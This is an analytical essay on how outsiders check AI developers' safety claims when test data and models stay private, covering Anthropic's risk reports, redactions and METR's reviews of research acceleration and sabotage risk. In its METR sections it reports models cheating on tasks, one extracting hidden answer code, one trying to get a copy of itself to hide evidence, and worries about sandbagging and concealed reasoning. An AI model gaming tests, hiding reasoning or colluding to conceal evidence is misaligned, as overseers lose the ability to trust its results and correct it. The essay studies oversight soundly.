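# Checking AI safety claims when the decisive inputs are private

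## What outsiders can check and what they must take on trust

Companies that build advanced AI models publish claims about how dangerous those models are. A company may say that its newest model gives too little help with biological weapons to matter, or that the model is unlikely to sabotage its users. Governments, customers and the public rely on such claims, but most of the evidence for them stays inside the company: the test questions, the model's answers, the training data and the model itself. Outsiders can therefore often confirm that the company followed its own procedure, but not whether the facts it used were right.

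The developer is the company that builds the model and makes the claim. Outside evaluators are people or bodies not on the developer's staff who test its models or review its claims. Developers make their fullest claims in risk reports, which argue that the danger from their models is at a stated level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is to publish one every three to six months under its voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Much in a risk report depends on thresholds, the measured levels at which a developer's policy or a law requires further action. The first version of Anthropic's policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, frameworks of this sort became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

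A redaction is the removal of information from a document before publication. For example, one entry in the table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report reads only "Appendix redacted". A compliance statement is a formal declaration by a company or its auditor that the company met a requirement.

### The parts of a safety claim

Real risk reports can run to a hundred pages, so an invented case is easier to take apart. Suppose a developer gives each new model 100 dangerous tasks, such as requests for help in making a nerve agent. The model fails a task if it provides the help. The developer may release a model that fails fewer than 5 of the 100, and it reports that its latest model failed 3. The claim then has four parts:

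1. Rule: the developer may release a model that fails fewer than 5 of 100 tasks.
2. Input: this model failed 3.
3. Calculation: 3 is less than 5.
4. Conclusion: the developer may release this model.

Many readers will take the conclusion to mean that the model is safe, but that is a stronger claim and needs a further premise about how good the rule is.

The reported count of 3 is a decisive input, meaning a fact, dataset, model or estimate that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. An error of one would be harmless, because the model still passes with a count of 4, but if the true count was 5, the developer should not have released it. The identity of the tested model is also a decisive input, although an announcement may omit it.

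An outsider can ask four questions about such a claim. Did the developer apply the rule correctly? Is the input accurate? Is the input complete, and is it about the right model? Is the rule a good test of safety?

### How a correct calculation can mislead

Anyone can confirm that the developer applied its rule correctly, because three is less than five. This is true in every variation that follows.

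The announcement can be inaccurate even if nobody lied. Suppose the model gave dangerous help on 7 tasks, and the developer used a second AI model to grade the answers. The grading model marked four of the harmful answers as refusals when they opened with a stern warning and then supplied the recipe. The developer would then announce 3, and an outsider who has only that number and the limit of 5 could not notice the error.

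The count can also be accurate but leave something out. Suppose the developer ran 120 tasks, discarded 20 because of software faults, and reported 3 failures on the remaining 100. If the model gave dangerous help on 4 of the discarded tasks, it failed 7 out of 120, or 5.8 percent, which is over the limit. Or suppose the developer tested the version it had in March, trained it further to make it faster, and released the result in May. The 3 failures were then counted on a version that customers will not use.

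Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained an omission of this sort. It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, partly because the company had filters that block dangerous answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports what the company disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking filters had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people with access produced about 133 million exchanges. The February assessment had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected its rating for that period from very low to low. The missing fact was decisive, though it moved the rating by only one step. Anthropic later searched the conversations. Its staff read the 62 flagged ones that came from neither its own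 teams nor deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. A large number of reviewed runs gives little reassurance to people who don't know what the runs were drawn from.

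Even if the reported 3 is accurate, complete and about the released model, the rule itself may be a poor test of safety. The tasks may be too easy, or so crudely worded that no serious attacker would phrase a request that way. Earlier training may have exposed the model to the same questions, which would make its good behaviour on them a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones. If the 100 tasks are a random sample, a model that gives help on 6 percent of all such requests will still pass about 28 percent of the time by chance. A limit on the number of failures also treats them all alike, although one working recipe for a nerve agent may be worse than twenty vague remarks about poisons.

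Developers can also change their rules. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Checking Anthropic's compliance cannot show whether the new threshold is better than the old one, because that depends on the weapons and the people who might build them.

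### Rule checks and input checks

A rule check confirms that a developer correctly applied a stated rule, test or calculation to the input it supplied. An input check confirms that the input is accurate, complete and about the system the claim describes. In the invented case, the rule check requires only two numbers and takes about a second. For the input check, an outside evaluator needs the tasks, the record of all 120 runs, the answers, the grades, and a way to confirm that the model that gave those answers is the one on sale. Neither check assesses whether the rule is any good.

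Under its policy, Anthropic is to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. This is close to a pure rule check, as Anthropic says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A good result would mean that the required reports appeared on time and went to the right people for approval, but not that their contents were correct.

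The distinction is older than the present generation of AI models. Joshua Kroll worked out much of it in his 2015 Princeton dissertation on government decisions made by computer, such as which taxpayers to audit. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) developed the idea for lawyers. Its main building block is the commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can later swap the data unnoticed. The paper compares it to a sealed document in safe keeping. An agency publishes separate commitments to its decision policy, the data about a case and the decision it reached. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed policy applied to the sealed data gives the sealed decision. The proof reveals nothing else about them.

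Kroll and colleagues used the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 residence visas a year, as their worked example. Applicants had long suspected favouritism, and in the 2012 lottery the State Department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. A proof that the official software, run on the sealed list of entries, picks the announced winners would address much of that suspicion. The researchers called the property they could prove "procedural regularity" and wrote that it does not make a policy a good one. In a footnote, they added that it is harder to prove that the sealed list matches the people who really applied, since an operator could add invented entries and give a winning place to anyone, but noted that research on secure voting offers ways to deal with this.

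The footnote applies more strongly to AI testing than to visas. Visa applicants know that they applied and can complain if the list omits them, but nobody outside the developer knows that a discarded test run existed. Commitments still help, because a developer that seals its 100 tasks and its limit of 5 before the test cannot replace the hard tasks afterwards or quietly raise the limit to 10. However, sealing a count does not prevent the developer from giving a false one.

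The idea also has roots in AI policy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called on developers, who were then issuing ethics principles that outsiders could not test, to make "verifiable claims" instead. These are statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can count for or against. Unlike "We take safety seriously", the statement "The model failed 3 of 100 tasks" qualifies even while the tasks are secret, because a later audit or a former employee could contradict it. The possibility of being contradicted gives a precise claim some value before anyone has checked the input. The paper also warned that being able to verify claims would not be enough for responsible development, partly because some important claims cannot be verified.

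How much outside evaluators can learn from checking inputs depends on their access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sorted audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and only at the highest level could they rule out deception serious enough to matter. In January 2026 the group placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

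### Why developers keep the inputs private

Outsiders need access to check the inputs, but there are good reasons not to publish everything. Proving a claim usually means exposing information that the person making it wants to protect. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) finds this problem well beyond AI, for instance when firms show each other their financial records over a deal that may collapse.

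The most obvious worry is theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Each evaluator who holds a copy adds another place it could be stolen from. Sharing could also expose trade secrets, such as training methods and the make-up of the training data. A trusted outside auditor could in principle see all this in confidence, but *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) observes that such an auditor needs rare expertise and strong security, and that there is often no candidate whom both sides trust.

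Test questions lose their value once they are public, because later models may learn them from the web. Questions can also leak without being published. The Next Web reported that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into its own training data. Other material is itself dangerous. In the invented case, the three failed tasks come with answers that might help someone make a weapon, and no responsible developer would publish them. For the same reason, developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons, as Brundage and colleagues noted in 2026. A full record of a model's attempted cyberattacks could likewise serve as a manual. Publishing the evidence could also violate the privacy of users whose conversations appear in it and of staff whose names and opinions appear in internal discussions.

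Most of these reasons for withholding information can also spare a developer embarrassment. Trade secrecy does so most easily, because the category is wide, the developer usually decides what falls into it, and a botched training run can count as proprietary information. Secrecy about dangerous details can hide a failed safeguard, secrecy about test questions can hide that they were easy, and staff privacy can hide that employees objected to a release. Withholding the weights conceals much less, because few readers could learn anything embarrassing from them, although an account of how well the developer guards them could be embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers' concerns about secrets, personal data and misuse are justifiable, but become a problem when they give developers a motive to evade scrutiny.

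Outsiders can't tell from a redaction which of the two motives was behind it. When Anthropic issued a report in February 2026 on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, it removed text that would raise the risk of misuse, along with commercially sensitive text where Anthropic itself judged that the public benefit didn't justify disclosure. For its August risk report, it had one of its own models read internal messages and documents and then review a draft. Anthropic published the review, which criticized the company for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, even though it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticism fair but left the redaction in place. It had also volunteered the eleven months of missing filters in the same report, so a redaction is weak evidence of a cover-up.

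Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason for it. If it appoints outside reviewers, they receive a nearly complete text and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. This outside review is required if the trust that oversees the company asks for it, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the redactions would keep a reader from assessing the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust decides whether the redactions are that serious.

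## Anthropic's threshold for doubled research speed

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also wrote that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read both the public and private versions of that claim and spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

Research speed matters because Anthropic uses its models to build their successors. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems. If each model speeds up work on the next, testers and regulators have less time to examine a model before a stronger one arrives.

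### What counts as doubling

Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or its models could start to improve twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the policy's conditions for such a doubling:

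1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, which means that a single year brings the progress that would take two at the baseline pace.
2. For the baseline, Anthropic looks both at the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and at the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.
3. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
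4. It must seem likely that a continuation of the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

Words such as "plausible" and "substantial" make this threshold harder to apply than a limit of 5 failures in 100. Two honest people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it.

Anthropic also notes in the policy that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the difference between the two. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements that use that power more efficiently. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three. Researchers also need computing power to test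 their ideas, so their labour is only one ingredient of software progress. If the two ingredients matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra's range for this step was four to nine times, and she raised it to perhaps ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, Cotra's arithmetic shows that researchers could feel 12 times faster while their company's models improved only twice as fast.

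Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. METR (2026) had objected in its review of that previous report that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could do all of it. The doubling conditions address this situation.

### Two versions of one estimate

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that research had sped up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

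METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the results appear in finished models.

Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 is below 2, so by the rule it had not reached the doubling, and its public sentence was correct. But the gap is only 1.5 percent, and research speed cannot be measured nearly that precisely. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.1 and normally distributed errors, there would be about a 38 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Even that standard error is more precise than anything METR later achieved. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers the chance somewhat, but not close to zero.

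Readers of the public report could not tell how close the call was, because "not yet by a factor of 2" fits an acceleration of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Leaving out how close the call was did not change the company's answer, unlike leaving out the missing weapons filters.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It did not conclude that Anthropic had been wrong, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how much doubt Anthropic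 should have expressed.

The words "observe or expect" complicate even the rule check. If Anthropic measured 1.97 in July and expected 2.2 by the winter, it arguably met the condition already. In that case, its forecasts were also decisive inputs, and applying the rule took more than comparing 1.97 with 2.

### What METR found inside the company

METR examined the acceleration directly between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of the material it reviewed, which also includes measurements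 from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its speedup and forecasts for a future model.

This was more access than METR had expected, but the evaluators worked from records and interviews. They neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. They could recalculate a trend from the scores and question the people who had interpreted it, but they relied on Anthropic for the unreleased models' scores.

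The main public measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The chance that the true ratio was above 2 would be roughly 40 percent if that interval captured every source of error, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

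When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier model Mythos Preview, had raised another possibility, that Anthropic inflates its scores by optimizing more heavily for its internal tests. This would raise the measured acceleration only if Anthropic had started doing it more than before.

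The baseline is another weak point. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. METR warned that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. If the fastest earlier pace was 20 percent above the average METR used, a ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

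Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which the company had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from the public models alone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one unreleased model, which Anthropic calls "Model 2", appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release it. Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees, so METR could place the unreleased ones on the same timeline as the rest. Outsiders without such data had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15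 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's overall judgment drew on more than AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It is also unclear how far these gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

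The threshold also requires AI to be a substantial cause of the doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. If 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than double, but the policy does not require AI to achieve the doubling alone.

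METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considered the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He argued that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more of it, because untested ideas are worth little. In the model he used, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only a little over half of the increase. Tadepalli put the share due to AI at less than half. But if the company bought the extra computing power only because AI enabled researchers to use it, AI arguably deserves some of the credit for that as well. Even a share somewhat below half might count as "substantial", so the threshold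 could still stand despite his objection.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both of METR's documents, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. In its review of the August report, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Redactions were a greater problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

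METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could publish the AECI trend, for example, but not key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. As Cotra points out, METR's reasons for crediting most of the speedup to AI are also missing. The public can therefore see a calculation with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, but not everything that supports the firmer judgment.

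Mowshowitz took this to mean that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. A reader who saw everything might still not know whether the figure was above 2. Even so, METR said the redactions left the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

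Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

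This reason is stronger here than it would be for most trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up faster than people can make it safe, then instructions for speeding it up are themselves dangerous. It is also consistent with the public statements of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and argued that the industry needs to slow down at this stage. Anthropic also gave METR the private report and let it publish a finding that made the company's August wording look too confident.

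The argument for secrecy is weaker for summary figures than for methods. A rival learns little from the number 1.97 about how to speed up research, and METR was able to publish it by November. Anthropic could have written "close to 2" in August without revealing any techniques.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic changed its position within three months of the August report, mostly in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the amended filing, on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

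On 6 November, Cotra went further and concluded from the public version of the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. She took METR's central estimate of about two at face value. Someone who gave more weight to the figure of 1.4 for all developers, or to the slow baseline, could reasonably disagree.

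On 9 November, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also deleted a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

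Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Test scores show an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than past scores. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. It also redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment.

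The lack of evidence is less troubling here than it was in August. If Anthropic wrongly declares the threshold met, the main result is some extra precautions, whereas wrongly saying it has not yet been met could delay precautions that people outside the company need. An admission against a developer's interest is also easier to believe than a reassurance, although a company selling shares may benefit from a reputation for fast research.

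It is less clear what the determination will change. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, it plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models' goals are safe, and better internal testing of its safeguards. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

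## What METR took on the developer's word, 2025 to 2026

Before its eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR had worked for more than a year with much less time and information. For its earlier reports on OpenAI and Anthropic, it typically had a few weeks, access to the model or to a draft of the company's own report, and the company's answers to its questions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although the companies let it use their models. It usually states which facts it accepted from the developer and which it tested itself, but some of the accepted facts later turned out to be wrong.

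### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks testing whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage their work, or keep itself running outside anyone's control. Its main measurement was the time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 15 minutes (95 percent confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4.5 hours), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

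METR also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models like GPT-5 write out their reasoning as they work, and METR had another AI model read this reasoning in 789 runs. METR found no clear evidence of sandbagging, though its staff noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested.

A harmless model would produce a modest score and innocent-looking reasoning, but so would a dangerous model that had learned to hide its abilities and intentions. To tell them apart, METR needed to know how OpenAI had trained GPT-5, so it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. OpenAI published summaries of six answers. The right-hand column explains why each one matters.

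| OpenAI's assurance | If it was false |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. | The low score would reflect the suppression, and someone might be able to undo it. |
| Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | The model might have learned to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, so 789 clean runs would prove little. |
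| METR's results fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute. | A score well below the trend could be a sign of sandbagging. |
| There was no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed. | METR's AI reader could have missed what it was looking for. |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. | A much higher score in a test inside the company could refute METR's estimate. |
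| OpenAI knew of no techniques or tools that drastically improved performance. | The 2 hours 15 minutes would describe METR's set-up, not the limit of the model. |

These were only examples. METR removed the checklist's exact wording from its public report, as staff member Sato explained in an online comment.

METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging and believed that a capable enough model could undermine its tests. It thought GPT-5 could do so undetected only after an unlikely jump in ability or in how well it could disguise its reasoning. OpenAI's answers helped persuade METR that no such jump had occurred and, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading.

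METR could test some of this itself. It went through GPT-5's failures and found at least seven tasks that the model never solved and that seemed truly beyond it. However, it could not check whether OpenAI had a better tool or a contradictory result. Several of the answers also concern only what OpenAI knew, so "no known evidence" is true even if nobody at the company has looked. In addition, a tool that raised the time horizon by half might not count as a drastic improvement.

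### The same questions for later models

METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR printed another table of assurances and wrote beneath it, "We have not independently verified these statements". For the assessment, it assumed they were true.

The new table differed in small ways. In August OpenAI had said it knew of no techniques that would drastically improve performance, whereas in November it said it had shared any such techniques with METR. OpenAI also said that it did not rely on the new model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical tasks without some human oversight. These assurances matter because a model trusted with such work could tamper with the evidence about itself. One line, probably left over from August, still refers to GPT-5's reasoning, so read literally it does not cover the new model.

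METR also depended on OpenAI to tell it which model it was testing. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said the second version was final. A day later OpenAI said a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the warning, METR might have published results that were accurate only for a faulty version of the model.

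OpenAI gave METR confidential information for its forecast as well. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming the company might have equally capable models in use about 60 days before release. After OpenAI shared more information, METR judged that an upper limit of 20 hours was justified. Readers can follow the projection, but they can't see the private information that made METR comfortable with the 20-hour limit.

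By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had replaced the checklist with a longer exercise. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims in the pilot's questionnaire. METR (2026) therefore still collected answers from the developer, but this time it did not publish a table of them.

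OpenAI gave METR more access to Sol than a customer would get, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without some of its safeguards. The main measurement still failed because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11 hours. It was 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

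METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had shared. In 2025, OpenAI's statements had supported a measurement METR had made itself, but for Sol, METR needed OpenAI's own scores to make up for a measurement that had failed.

METR drew some reassurance from OpenAI's reports of Sol's bad behaviour inside the company, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report such incidents would probably catch worse ones. That inference is fair if OpenAI shared a representative set of incidents. METR added that future models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade the monitoring, and that tests before release could not rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

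OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. It did not make METR change any conclusions, but METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### A wrong answer on Anthropic's checklist

In the same period, METR began to review Anthropic's own safety arguments. The first was a pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take actions on their own that would contribute to a catastrophe. METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude models, but for this review it mainly read documents, including the unredacted report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and asked the company questions from August to October 2025.

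METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the full wording of the checklist Anthropic received, but not the answers. OpenAI had done the opposite, so in neither case can the public set an exact question beside its exact answer. The wording shows how much METR wanted to rule out. Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between the words it wrote, which might let it scheme without leaving a trace;
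- nobody had seen the model play dumb at any point in its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this;
- Anthropic had not penalized the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning;
- METR knew of every surprising ability or innovation that would substantially affect the risk;
- Anthropic had held back nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

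The last question would cover almost any omission, provided the person answering knew about the missing fact and saw that it was important.

To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees see them, so that anyone who knew they were wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out a call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence about a company with many separate teams.

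The simpler step of asking for details worked better. In its first response, Anthropic had said there was negligible training pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR did so, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its report as a result.

This answer corresponds to the second row of OpenAI's table. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to stop writing about it but continue to misbehave. METR said its doubts on this point slightly reduced its confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low because Opus 4 was not very capable. The same error about a stronger model could have been decisive. Anthropic's mistake shows that a developer can get this question wrong, apparently without meaning to, though it does not show that OpenAI's answer was also wrong.

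Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. METR learned something about Anthropic's method but could not directly verify the estimate, so it had to take it on trust. Anthropic also redacted the estimate from the public report. METR said only two redacted items were material to its assessment, this estimate and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

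### What the private version added for Claude Opus 4.6

The next sabotage review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published it on 12 March in two versions, one for Anthropic's draft of 11 February and one for the revised draft of 3 March.

Anthropic removed five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five in the unredacted report and said that they had little influence on its conclusions. It thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, but that disclosing the rest would have hurt the company without telling the public much about the risk.

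METR learned more by asking questions. It sent Anthropic more than two dozen, and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) notes where the answers changed METR's mind. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then supplied further results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Its staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found that they did not look more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection to a minor one. If Anthropic had not disclosed the failures, METR would have had no obvious way to discover them.

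Another answer concerned a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In the published results, Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. This was good news about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

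Private information also weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous new goals unlikely. After learning more about the changes in scale and training, and looking at its own tests, METR thought the two models might differ too much for good behaviour in one to be strong evidence of how the other would behave. During publication review, METR rephrased this point to reveal less about the changes. It said the removed information was not essential to any of its major conclusions.

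METR's own tests were less reassuring than Anthropic's. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it used different equipment and methods to detect cheating. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

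### The survey answer that Anthropic miscounted

Both the sabotage report and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The survey was the risk report's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research, because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests that the scores could not rule much out.

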